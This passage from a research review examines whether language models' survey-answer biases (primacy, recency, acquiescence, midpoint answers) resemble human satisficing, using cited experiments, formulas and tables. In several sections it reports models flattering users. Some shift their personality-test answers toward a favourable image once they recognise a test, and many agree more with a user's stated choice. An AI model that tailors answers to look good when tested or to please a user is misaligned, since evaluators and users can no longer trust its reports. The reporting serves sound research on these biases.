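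Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that none of this resembles primacy in people, and Tjuatja and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models' response biases at around the same time. Word frequency explains the preference for "A" and "I" without reference to effort. The history matters mainly because studies that label options A, B, C and D and change only the order of the options may still be measuring a preference for letters.

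### Recency in nine models

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran one of the largest tests on real survey questions. They put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to nine models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and four of Meta's Llama models. Each question came in 12 versions. One reversed the order of the options, and others introduced typing errors, paraphrased the question or changed the scale. Each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The researchers prompted the models to pick an option and reply only with its label.

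Rupprecht and colleagues expected primacy but found recency in all nine models. They counted how often each model chose the option that originally came first, such as "very important", and how often it chose the same option after the reversal put it last. The count rose in every model, by a median of 82%. The increases ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with the largest in Llama 3.1 8B.

The agreement between nine models from six developers is impressive, but the percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how rarely the option was chosen to begin with. Each model gave 1,550 answers in each order. If the count for an option rose from 30 to 638, it would increase by 2,027%, a shift of 39 percentage points. A rise from 10 to 213 would be almost the same percentage increase, but a shift of only 13 points.

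Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions when the options were reversed, and Mistral's 7B model did so on 68%, although the smallest Llama model never did. When Rupprecht and colleagues instead simulated typing errors by replacing random letters in the questions, the share of unchanged distributions was within about five percentage points of the share under reversal in six of the nine models. Much of the instability is therefore not specific to order, but the consistent lean towards the last option still needs explaining.

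The lean toward recency is less certain because reversing the list also moved "don't know" from the end to the beginning. The combined share of "don't know" and invalid answers fell from 18.8% to 1.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 8.1% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of those answers presumably went to the option now last, which would inflate the effect. The fall itself fits recency, since "don't know" lost support when it moved to the front, but in the smallest Llama model the combined share rose from 14.6% to 28.3%.

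It is also unclear whether reversing the options changed their number labels. Rupprecht and colleagues describe a reversal in which the numbers stay in order, so that "very important" changes from 1 to 5, but in the example they print, each option keeps its own number. If the numbers stayed in order, a preference for high numbers would look like recency. The question in the printed example also names the options in their original order before the list gives them in reverse, so the model reads them in both orders.

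*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a similar lean toward later options in a smaller experiment with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Flipping the response scale for a random half of the answers shifted the normalised average by about 0.20 in that direction. The shift appeared for every demographic group the model was asked to represent, whether a prompt described the group or the model had extra training on text from it. This counts against the explanation that the model imitates people, because a model that reproduced people's habits should show different order effects for different groups. The paper attributes the effect to the underlying model.

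### Primacy in ten conditions

An experiment on a newer model found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model, two short documents that contradicted each other. One might recommend the project-management method Agile, and the other its rival, Waterfall. The model had to say in one word which to use.

Fitch ran 13 such pairs of words through a design that separates position from the model's liking for particular words. Let e be the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses Waterfall over Agile. Each pair appears in four versions, which vary both the order of the words and which of them comes from the more recent source. Waterfall comes last in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3, so the position effect is

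$$\text{position effect} = \frac{e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4}{4}$$

A negative value means primacy. If the model tends to choose the word "Waterfall" regardless of position, all four values of e rise by the same amount and the preference cancels out. This precaution was necessary because, in a pilot without it, word preferences alone produced a swing six times the size of the position effect in the main experiment's cleanest condition.

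The position effect was negative in all ten conditions, ranging from −0.172 to −0.884. The formula gives half the difference between coming first and coming last, so moving a word from last place to first multiplied its odds by about 1.4 in the weakest condition and 5.9 in the strongest. The conditions differed only in their headings and sentence phrasing, while the disagreement between the documents stayed the same.

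Primacy was strongest when the documents had neutral headings such as "Document A" and were identical except for the recommended word, which left only position to distinguish the two recommendations. Presenting one document as an official guideline and the other as a team update reduced the effect in this case, but not when both documents had "is" directly before the recommended word. In the cleanest condition, where both headings and text described the source, the description had about four times as much influence as position.

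Fitch tested one small model, using conflicting documents rather than survey options. The fivefold range may be somewhat exaggerated, because only the conditions with reworded documents average over two ways of assigning the wording. Even so, a choice between two equally acceptable answers is close to Simon's original case, in which order decides among options that all reach the aspiration level. If rewording a sentence can change the effect this much, a single prompt cannot establish how strong a model's primacy is.

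### What changes the direction

Survey questions and conflicting documents differ in many ways, so the contrast between these two studies might come from the task. One way to remove this difference is to offer meaningless options. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) told eight models many times that they had to pick one of several random letters. They report results for four and five options. The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaned towards the middle of the five-option list.

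| Model | Lean with four options | Lean with five options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First | Fourth or last |
| GPT-4o mini | First | First |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Last | Fourth or last |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First | First |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Last | Middle |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | First | First |

The Llama models leaned towards the first option here, whereas slightly later Llama models leaned towards the last in Rupprecht and colleagues' survey. GPT-3.5 Turbo's leaning reversed when the list grew by one option. Models also showed these leanings when choosing a random letter, a task with no work to skip because no letter is a better answer than another. A person might well pick the first letter too, but that would not count as satisficing.

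The leanings carry over to questions that have right answers. When Jeong and colleagues put every correct answer in the position a model had chosen least often, Claude 3 Haiku's score on a standard exam fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 63.3% to 61.3%. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.1% without option letters and 64.6% with the options shuffled, but only 23.8% with both changes, which is roughly what guessing would give. An error in matching its answers to the shuffled options seems a more likely explanation than Jeong and colleagues' view that this score shows the model's true level of knowledge.

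The answer format can also switch a model between primacy and recency. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on models that side with their users, checked for order effects and found that most were small. Being listed first gave an option an average advantage of 2.1 percentage points in the models' opening answers, almost exactly the size of the recency effect that Holbrook and colleagues found in telephone surveys. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict in an open format, but towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no and by 12.9 points in a forced choice.

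Whether a model favours the first or second answer can also depend on the question. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV compared pairs of people's survey responses, judging which showed more knowledge of how interest rates are set in one study and which expressed more uncertainty about the US debt ceiling in the other. The flip rates were nearly the same, at 8.8% and 8.5%, but JEV favoured the second response by 3.6 percentage points in the interest-rate study and showed almost no preference for either position in the debt-ceiling study.

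Few of these flips were random, since repeating an identical request changed the winner only 1.4% of the time. In the first study, the flips were concentrated in pairs where the model's confidence was lowest. Almost none of the 12,103 pairs on which it gave its choice a probability above 95% changed with the order. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that the position effect probably depends on the question rather than being a fixed trait of the model.

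The order in which people appear in a story can also affect models' answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares human and model reactions to scenarios about men and women in different professions, varying who came first. Order had no significant effect on people's reactions for any profession. It had a large effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's reactions, and the effect differed greatly between professions, so an average over professions would have hidden most of this variation.

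Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, placed the passage needed to answer a question at the top, middle or bottom of a set of passages, in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. They found that the preferred position depended mainly on the model, with some variation between languages. Qwen 2.5 7B did better when the passage came late. They contrast this with the theoretical result of Wu and colleagues that causal attention favours early tokens. Both results can hold if something else in the model outweighs the effect of causal attention.

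*Lost in the Middle* (2025) offers an explanation for two such opposing tendencies, based on models trained to repeat the items of a list in any order. Recency suits text in which the information needed next is usually recent. Primacy seems to come from processing the list strictly from start to finish. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads in one direction, recalled the first items almost perfectly and usually began with the first one. T5, a model that reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list and showed no primacy. If an ordinary language model has both tendencies, small differences in training or wording could decide which is stronger. This would explain the unstable direction without appealing to effort, although it doesn't yet predict which tendency will be stronger on a given prompt.

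### Is this the survey signature?

In people, the direction of an order effect is a large part of the evidence for satisficing, and it usually matches the theory's prediction for the medium. But language models show both primacy and recency within a single medium, and GPT-5 mini shows both within a single study. If both effects in written lists counted as support for satisficing, only the absence of any order effect could count against it. So on present evidence, an order effect in a model's answers is not the sign of satisficing that survey researchers look for.

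A defender of the theory can reply that its central claim is that a satisficer takes the first acceptable option it considers, whether that option is near the start or the end of the list. The medium matters for people because it affects the order in which they consider the options. Nobody knows in what order a model considers its options, or whether the idea of an order applies within a single forward pass. The last option is closest to where the answer begins, so some models might in effect consider it first. Satisficing could then produce recency in one model and primacy in another.

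This is a reasonable reply, but it lets the theory fit any result unless someone measures the order of consideration separately. With models that reason in writing, researchers could do this at least roughly, by recording which option the reasoning takes up first and whether it stops at the first acceptable one. If the model is satisficing, its choices should follow the order of discussion even where that differs from the order in which the options are listed. The written reasoning may not reveal everything that determines the answer, but it is better evidence than the answer letter alone.

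The simplest rival explanation, that a model has a fixed preference for certain positions, also fits these findings poorly. Under the formula proposed by Zheng and colleagues, applied to positions instead of letters, such a preference multiplies an option's odds by the same factor on every question. But in Fitch's results the factor for Gemma 4 ranged from 1.4 to 5.9, and a fixed preference cannot explain GPT-5 mini's change of direction. A preference that varies with the wording could explain both results, but until someone can say how it varies, that explanation is as flexible as satisficing.

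One prediction separates the two accounts whether the model favors early or late options. A satisficer never accepts an option below its aspiration level, so a plainly bad option should gain nothing from a better position. A position preference that multiplies the odds should help bad options too. If it doubles them, an option that the model chooses 2% of the time will rise to almost 4%. Detecting such a small change takes thousands of repetitions, which is impractical with people but feasible with a model.

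## Acquiescence

Krosnick explained acquiescence as a way to save effort. A person thinks of a reason to accept the statement, finds it good enough and stops before considering reasons to reject it. He estimated the effect in people at about 10%. A language model that says "yes" too often might be doing something similar, but it might also be biased toward the word "yes" or toward agreeing with its user.

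### Separating agreement from the word "yes"

On a rating scale, the usual remedy is to add reverse-keyed items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer x as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's true position, b is a lean towards agreeing and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. If F and R are the respondent's average answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the two quantities can be estimated separately:

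$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose someone rates both "Most politicians can be trusted" and "Most politicians cannot be trusted" at 4 on a five-point scale. The estimate of trust is 3, which is neutral, and the lean is +1. Someone who answers 5 and 3 has the same lean but trusts politicians somewhat, with an estimate of 4. A questionnaire with only the first statement would overstate the trust of both people by a point.

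Yes-or-no questions are more complicated, because "yes" does not always mean accepting the statement. The table shows how four simple respondents would answer questions about a contract clause. Only the first has an opinion about the clause.

| Question | Thinks the clause is valid | Accepts any statement | Always says "yes" | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that the clause is valid? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
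| Do you agree that the clause is void? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do you disagree that the clause is valid? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Do you disagree that the clause is void? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Asking only whether the clause is valid can't distinguish a respondent who believes it is from one who accepts any statement. The experiment needs other evidence of what the respondent thinks, such as a neutral choice between "valid" and "void".

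### Early tests on opinion polls

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families for acquiescence and four other effects known from surveys of people. For acquiescence, they rewrote 176 neutral two-option questions from American opinion polls as leading questions. One asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the leading version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Each model answered each version 50 times. As a check, they also added typing errors and scrambled letters to the questions, changes that hardly affect people's answers.

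No model showed the human pattern on all five effects, and all nine reacted to some of the misspellings. The results for acquiescence alone are less negative. Agreement rose significantly in six models, by 2 to 19 percentage points, and fell significantly in one. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose by only 5.5 points, while misspelling the same questions moved the answers by 12 to 29 points. The evidence is most convincing for three models whose agreement rose by 7 to 19 points and whose answers to these questions did not change significantly with misspellings. All three are versions of the largest Llama 2 model, so they are not really independent.

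The wording also makes the rises hard to interpret. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun objects that phrases like "wouldn't you say" are ambiguous, since a "yes" can mean agreement or disagreement, and that negative wording is also known to affect people's answers.

A later experiment shows how much such wording can matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* asked 29 models, mostly with reasoning off or set low, what follows from sentences containing words like "probably" and "might". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but to 84.5% of the same questions when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 10.0% and 66.4%. The two forms are logically equivalent, but "Is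 it not correct that" can also sound like a request for confirmation, and the models may have answered it as one, as many people would. A rise in agreement after "Wouldn't you agree" might likewise be a response to the hint in the question.

### Braun's five phrasings

Braun ran a larger test with simpler wording. He used 7,595 legal texts from nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. One task asked whether a sentence defines a term, and another whether a contract clause caps a party's liability. He put each question in five ways, with the instruction to answer in one word:

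- a neutral choice, such as "Valid" or "Void"
- a plain question ("Is this clause valid?")
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

The table gives the English results as percentages of about 3,400 questions, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | Chose the first option | "Yes" to plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Don't you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" |
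|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 57% |

In every case, the models accepted a statement less often than they chose the same answer in the neutral version, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. Braun concluded that in English they lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

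The first part of this is sound, but the tendency to answer "no" is doubtful. Braun infers it from how common "no" was even in answer to "Do you disagree", where it means accepting the statement. He compared these answers with the number of times the model had chosen the *second* option in the neutral version. But answering "no" when asked "Do you disagree that the clause is valid?" corresponds to choosing the first option. Compared with the number of times the first option was chosen, "no" was less common than it should have been in all five models.

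A simpler check is to add up the two columns. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree", so the two percentages should add up to 100. A lean towards "yes" raises the total and a lean towards "no" lowers it. The total is between 120 and 130 for four of the models and 98 for GPT-4o, so most of them leaned towards "yes" on this pair of questions. In Polish the total is above 100 for all five models, and in German it is above 100 for two.

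In Braun's figures, the models rejected statements that they had accepted as one of two options. This may be due to a flaw in the neutral version rather than to the opposite of acquiescence. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between "Cap" and "Uncapped", it answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although only half contained a cap. When Braun asked whether it agreed that there was a cap, its accuracy rose from 50% to 86%, so most of the additional "no" answers on this task were correct.

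All of Braun's texts are legal, although three of the tasks are about language rather than law. He tried only one wording of each phrasing and never asked about the opposite statement. His experiment is good evidence that these models did not acquiesce as people do, but it doesn't establish what they did instead.

### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models answer as people described to them and judge 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings were on the supportive side. When they had to say "yes" or "no", 60.7% of the answers were supportive. The share was 65.7% when 1 stood for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% when the researchers swapped the numbers, so the word "no" can't be the main cause of the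 drop. People seem to show the opposite pattern. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in a yes-or-no format than on a scale.

The comparison assumes that anyone who rates a statement at 6 should also say "yes" to it, but a respondent could reasonably give a lukewarm 6 and still say "no" when forced to choose. The gap may therefore show that models set a higher bar for "yes" than people do, not that their answers are inconsistent.

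Lu and colleagues' second task is better evidence of a preference for the word "no", because it includes opposite questions about the same headlines. The models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. They said "no" to "is this headline positive?" 77% of the time and "no" to "is this headline negative?" 59% of the time. These percentages add up to 136, whereas a consistent respondent's would add up to 100.

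Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, takes the separation further, using 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas from ten Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Huang asked the models, in separate questions, whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. Another version replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang defines verdict attachment as a model's tendency to affirm both approval and opposition even when the words, labels and positions are balanced. This tendency comes closest to acquiescence in the strict sense, since it can't be a preference for the word "yes".

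Results from two models show why the separation matters. With reasoning off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an action when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21, and the model had almost no verdict attachment, though some of its replies were unusable. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had the largest verdict attachment of all, at 42 points, but an ordinary check would have found little wrong because its gap on the same test with reasoning off was only 8 points. A lean against the word "yes" presumably hid the attachment in the ordinary questions.

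Reasoning helped in both cases, as satisficing theory predicts. Sonnet 4.5's gap shrank by 70 points, and Luna's verdict attachment fell to 32 points at low effort and 22 at a higher setting. The benefit was uneven, though. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum setting nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word.

Huang's other results are harder to reconcile with strong satisficing, in which the respondent skips judgement. The models' ratings of the same dilemmas were fairly stable across 24 versions of the rating question. The ratings also agreed closely with the decisions the models wrote in their own words (median correlation .87). A rating is about as short as a "yes", so the models had a usable judgement without writing more, and the yes-or-no format distorted it. The distortion was largest on dilemmas where a model rated the two courses of action similarly, and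 almost disappeared where it clearly favoured one.

A simple correction can remove some of the distortion in smaller models. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models and removed their preferences for particular answers by adjusting the answer probabilities. The adjustment depended on the model, the dataset and the prompt format, so the distortion can't be a single fixed preference for "yes" or "no". Even so, if the answers were poor because the models did too little thinking, this correction would not be expected to repair them, since it adds no thinking.

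### Personality questionnaires and looking good

Personality questionnaires often contain reverse-keyed items, so they allow a direct comparison between models and people. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", and the correlations between ordinary and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.69 to −.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations ranged from +.61 to +.81, meaning that models that agreed more with ordinary items also tended to agree more with their opposites.

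Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the differences between models to this kind of lean, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. These percentages make the models look more extreme than they are, because models differ so little in their estimated traits that even a moderate lean accounts for most of the variation between them. In absolute terms, the typical lean of the ten proprietary models was about the same as the median person's on two traits and roughly twice as large on two others.

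The direction of the bias is more of a problem for satisficing theory. Some models agreed too much, but others disagreed too much. Krosnick's account explains why a careless respondent would accept a statement, but not why one would reject both a statement and its opposite. A preference for a particular number on the scale could produce either pattern.

A model may also agree with an item because the item describes something attractive. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of varying size. GPT-4's scores were on average 1.20 human standard deviations more flattering when it received 20 questions at a time instead of one. It appeared more outgoing, open, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic. Acquiescence alone cannot explain this pattern,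 because agreeing with statements such as "I worry about things" makes a respondent look more neurotic.

Rewording the items helps separate the two biases. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when agreement always meant more of the trait, and 0.54 when it always meant less. Social desirability bias should have the same effect in both versions, whereas acquiescence should raise scores in one and lower them in the other. If the two effects add, the midpoint of about 0.85 is a rough estimate of social desirability bias, and the remaining 0.3 in each direction comes from the wording. That remainder may be acquiescence, or GPT-4 may have handled the negated items less well.

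Salecha and colleagues think the models adjust their answers when they recognise a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. With longer batches, the models' answers moved in the flattering direction on every trait. If the models had become careless, their answers should have become less discriminating instead.

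### Acquiescence and sycophancy

Unlike sycophancy, acquiescence does not require a user with an opinion, only a statement to agree with. If a user writes, "I think this clause is void. Do you agree that it is valid?", a sycophantic model will say "no" and an acquiescent model will say "yes".

Many tests don't distinguish acquiescence from sycophancy. The prompts in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) give a user's opinion and add a question such as "Don't you agree?", so a model that agrees with everything will count as sycophantic. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly in both orders and counts how many of those answers change after the user states a wrong opinion.

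The best evidence on whether the two go together comes from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 106 models, including many released in 2026. The questions concern 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. In the neutral version, the user asks "Is Luna the better choice?" and, in a separate conversation, asks the same about Willow. Since both can't be better, a model that says "yes" each time is acquiescing. GPT-3.5 Turbo said "yes" 91% of the time, so it must often have endorsed both options. The average across all models was 48%, falling to 31% when the question mentioned both options. Claude Opus 4.8 said "yes" 1% of the time. Parikh warns that a "no" may be a refusal to choose, but it is not acquiescence.

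Sycophancy was much more widespread. When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 percentage points on average. Most of these models therefore agreed more with the user's choice even though they did not answer "yes" too often to neutral questions.

Parikh also tried adding "right?" or "maybe?" to a statement of the user's choice. "Luna is the better choice, right?" made many recent models *less* likely to agree than the neutral question did, by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Reasoning does not seem to explain this, because some models that don't reason also agreed less, while DeepSeek V3.2, which can reason, agreed more. Nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Satisficing theory does not obviously explain this difference, since changing one word does not make the decision harder.

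How often a model said "yes" to neutral questions was almost unrelated to how it reacted to "right?" (correlations below .2 in size). But acquiescence can still distort a measure of sycophancy. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the extra agreement after "right?" fell from 24 points to 6 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 16 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 72B. The apparent sycophancy of these older models was therefore largely a habit of saying "yes". The newer models remained resistant after the change.

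Some open models are available at several stages of training, so researchers can see when sycophancy develops. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of the phrase "I've settled on" rose from 19 points to 42 after developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The questions were no harder after that stage, so the increase is better explained as a habit from post-training than as a way of saving effort.

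## Non-differentiation, midpoint answers and "don't know"

In Krosnick's theory, rating every item alike and saying "don't know" are signs of strong satisficing. Midpoint answers are another way to avoid taking a position. Most of the evidence on these patterns in language models comes from synthetic respondents, models told to answer as a described person would. This complicates the evidence, because a sample can look uniform when its respondents answer alike, even if each one distinguishes carefully between the items.

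### Uniform within a person or across people

Suppose two respondents rate five items on a five-point scale.

| Respondent | Ratings | Variance | Share given the most common rating | Endpoints (1 or 5) | Midpoint (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The variance is the average squared distance of a respondent's ratings from their mean. Both means are 3. A's squared distances are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.4, while B's are 4, 1, 4, 0 and 1, which average 2. By every measure in the table, A differentiates less than B.

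Suppose 100 synthetic respondents give exactly B's ratings. Each one differentiates well between items, but no item has any spread across the sample. In another sample, half the respondents give every item a 2 and the other half give every item a 4. Everyone is straightlining, but each item has a standard deviation of 1 across the sample. Satisficing theory is about uniformity within a respondent's answers, as in the second sample. The uniformity in the first sample is a failure to reproduce the differences between people, which is often what researchers mean when they say that synthetic samples vary too little.

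### The Lithuanian audit

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had filled in a questionnaire in the spring of 2020. The questionnaire has 68 items in four scales, which cover work performance, attitudes to change, engagement with change and engagement with work, and are divided into 12 subscales. Each model answered as 100 of these employees. For each employee, the model was given a short profile, including age, job role, sector and how much change the workplace was going through, and answered all 68 items in one reply, with reasoning off or set low. The prompt included an instruction to use the full scale, because several models had settled on middle answers in pilot runs.

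| Measure | People | Average of the models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one respondent's ratings | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.66 to 1.03 |
| Ratings at either end of the scale | 27% | 5% | 0% to 15% |
| Ratings at the midpoint | 21% | 38% | 26% to 50% |
| Pairs of subscales that are not distinct | 33% | 67% | 33% to 92% |
| Acquiescence, in human standard deviations | 0 | +0.24 | −0.54 to +1.26 |

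All 37 models had a lower standard deviation in their ratings than people did, chose the endpoints less often and chose the midpoint more often. The standard deviations may be misleading, because 17 of the items have a seven-point scale and the other 51 a five-point scale. If Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė pooled the raw ratings, as their description suggests, a respondent who always chose the midpoint would give 51 threes and 17 fours, for a standard deviation of 0.43 instead of zero. One who always chose the top rating would have a standard deviation of 0.87, higher than the average model's. The endpoint and midpoint shares don't have this problem, and they also suggest that the models' ratings varied less than people's.

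The row on subscales is based on correlations across respondents, so it doesn't show whether any single respondent gave uniform answers. Two subscales count as not distinct if items from different subscales correlate almost as strongly as items from the same one (a ratio above 0.85). *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), the follow-up audit of 47 models that write their answers, suggests that much of this lack of distinction comes from a general rise in correlations. The average correlation between items was 0.36 in the median model and 0.25 in the 100 real people. But correlations within a subscale still exceeded those between subscales by 0.17, about the same margin as in people.

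The 13 reverse-keyed items give a better check on individual answers. A straightliner gives "I usually resist new ideas" the same rating as a statement welcoming new ideas, so the gap between the average ratings of ordinary and reverse-keyed items is zero. In the follow-up, this gap (ordinary minus reverse-keyed) was 2.00 points for people and 1.20 for the median model. The models therefore responded to the content of the items, though less strongly than people did. The first version of the original audit used this gap as its index of acquiescence, which made attentive answers look like agreement. The corrected index, shown in the table, averages the ratings of the two kinds of item.

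Two other findings count against strong satisficing. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent the same 30 profiles to each model 20 times, 23 of 31 models gave subscale scores at least as stable as those of people who take such questionnaires twice, so most models were not choosing at random. The models' answers also depended on the profile. Changing only the job role between manager and non-manager moved the scores by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing only the gender moved them by 0.06, and the real employees showed no significant gender difference.

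The signatures also did not appear together. All six Claude models used the midpoint far more than people did, but they acquiesced slightly less. Across the 37 models, the correlation between acquiescence and narrowness of ratings, calculated from the audit's figures, is about −.2. If a single tendency to save effort produced both signatures, the correlation should be positive.

Krosnick and Alwin worried that non-differentiation would distort researchers' conclusions, and the models' answers did so here. Among the real employees, those with a better attitude to change rated their own performance higher, partly because they were more engaged in their work. The size of this indirect effect was 0.16 in people, but the median across the models was 0.42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used each model's answers to fit a formula for predicting performance, then tested the formulas on real employees.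 On average, the formulas predicted performance less accurately than assuming the same performance for everyone (R² of −0.14, against 0.28 for a formula fitted to people).

The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for overall similarity to the human data. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, and a purely statistical generator fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82. The follow-up found that a second sample of 100 real people can score below the best models, so the score can be used to tell good synthetic samples from bad ones, but not to tell the best synthetic samples from real ones.

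### One impression or a copied rating?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė offer two hypotheses for why the models fail to separate subscales. A model may form one overall impression of the persona, such as "hardworking", and apply it to items that people distinguish. Or it may settle on a rating early, perhaps a 4 for positive statements, and reuse it for items with similar wording. The second mechanism looks more like straightlining, although a model doesn't save effort by continuing a pattern in the text.

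One way to separate the two is to split the questionnaire so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried this with five models and 30 profiles, sending either one scale or one subscale at a time. They measured the shift in scores as the average change divided by how much the change varied between respondents. The shifts ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 with one scale at a time, and from 0.28 to 1.26 with one subscale at a time. If their noise estimate for 100 respondents scales with sample size in the usual way, repeating an identical request with 30 profiles would produce shifts of about 0.16. So seeing the rest of the questionnaire affects the scores, but they did not test whether splitting it made the ratings less uniform.

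The follow-up provides some indirect evidence. It also tested 14 decision models, which, like JEV, return a probability for each scale point instead of writing text. These models answer each item separately, so they have no earlier rating to copy. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded each model's average predicted rating to a whole number, 22% to 43% of the ratings were still at the midpoint and at most 20% were at the endpoints. Ratings can therefore be compressed even when a model cannot copy earlier ones.

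Writing out the answers may still make midpoint choices more common. GPT-6 Luna chose the midpoint 45% of the time when it wrote out all 68 answers, but 27% of the time as a decision model. That difference could have other causes, because the two versions received different prompts through different services and may not have the same weights.

The decision models also support the idea of an overall impression. In their average predicted ratings, a single dimension accounted for 52% to 85% of the variation between respondents, so the profile moved nearly all the items up or down together. In the same 100 people's actual answers, it accounted for 33%. Part of this difference arises because average predictions leave out the random variation in real answers.

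### Typical answers

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer another explanation for sameness across synthetic respondents. They built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini then answered 15 other questions from the survey in character. Each question was a separate request with no history, so the models could not reuse an earlier rating.

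The persona's attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5 mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The models' answers correlated more strongly with an estimate of the typical answer for a given profile (.59 and .55) than the real people's answers did (.44), but their correlations with the actual person's answers were only .28 and .26. Asking GPT-5 mini the same question repeatedly did not restore the missing individual variation, because the variation between its answers was only 12% as large as the part of the human variation that the persona does not explain.

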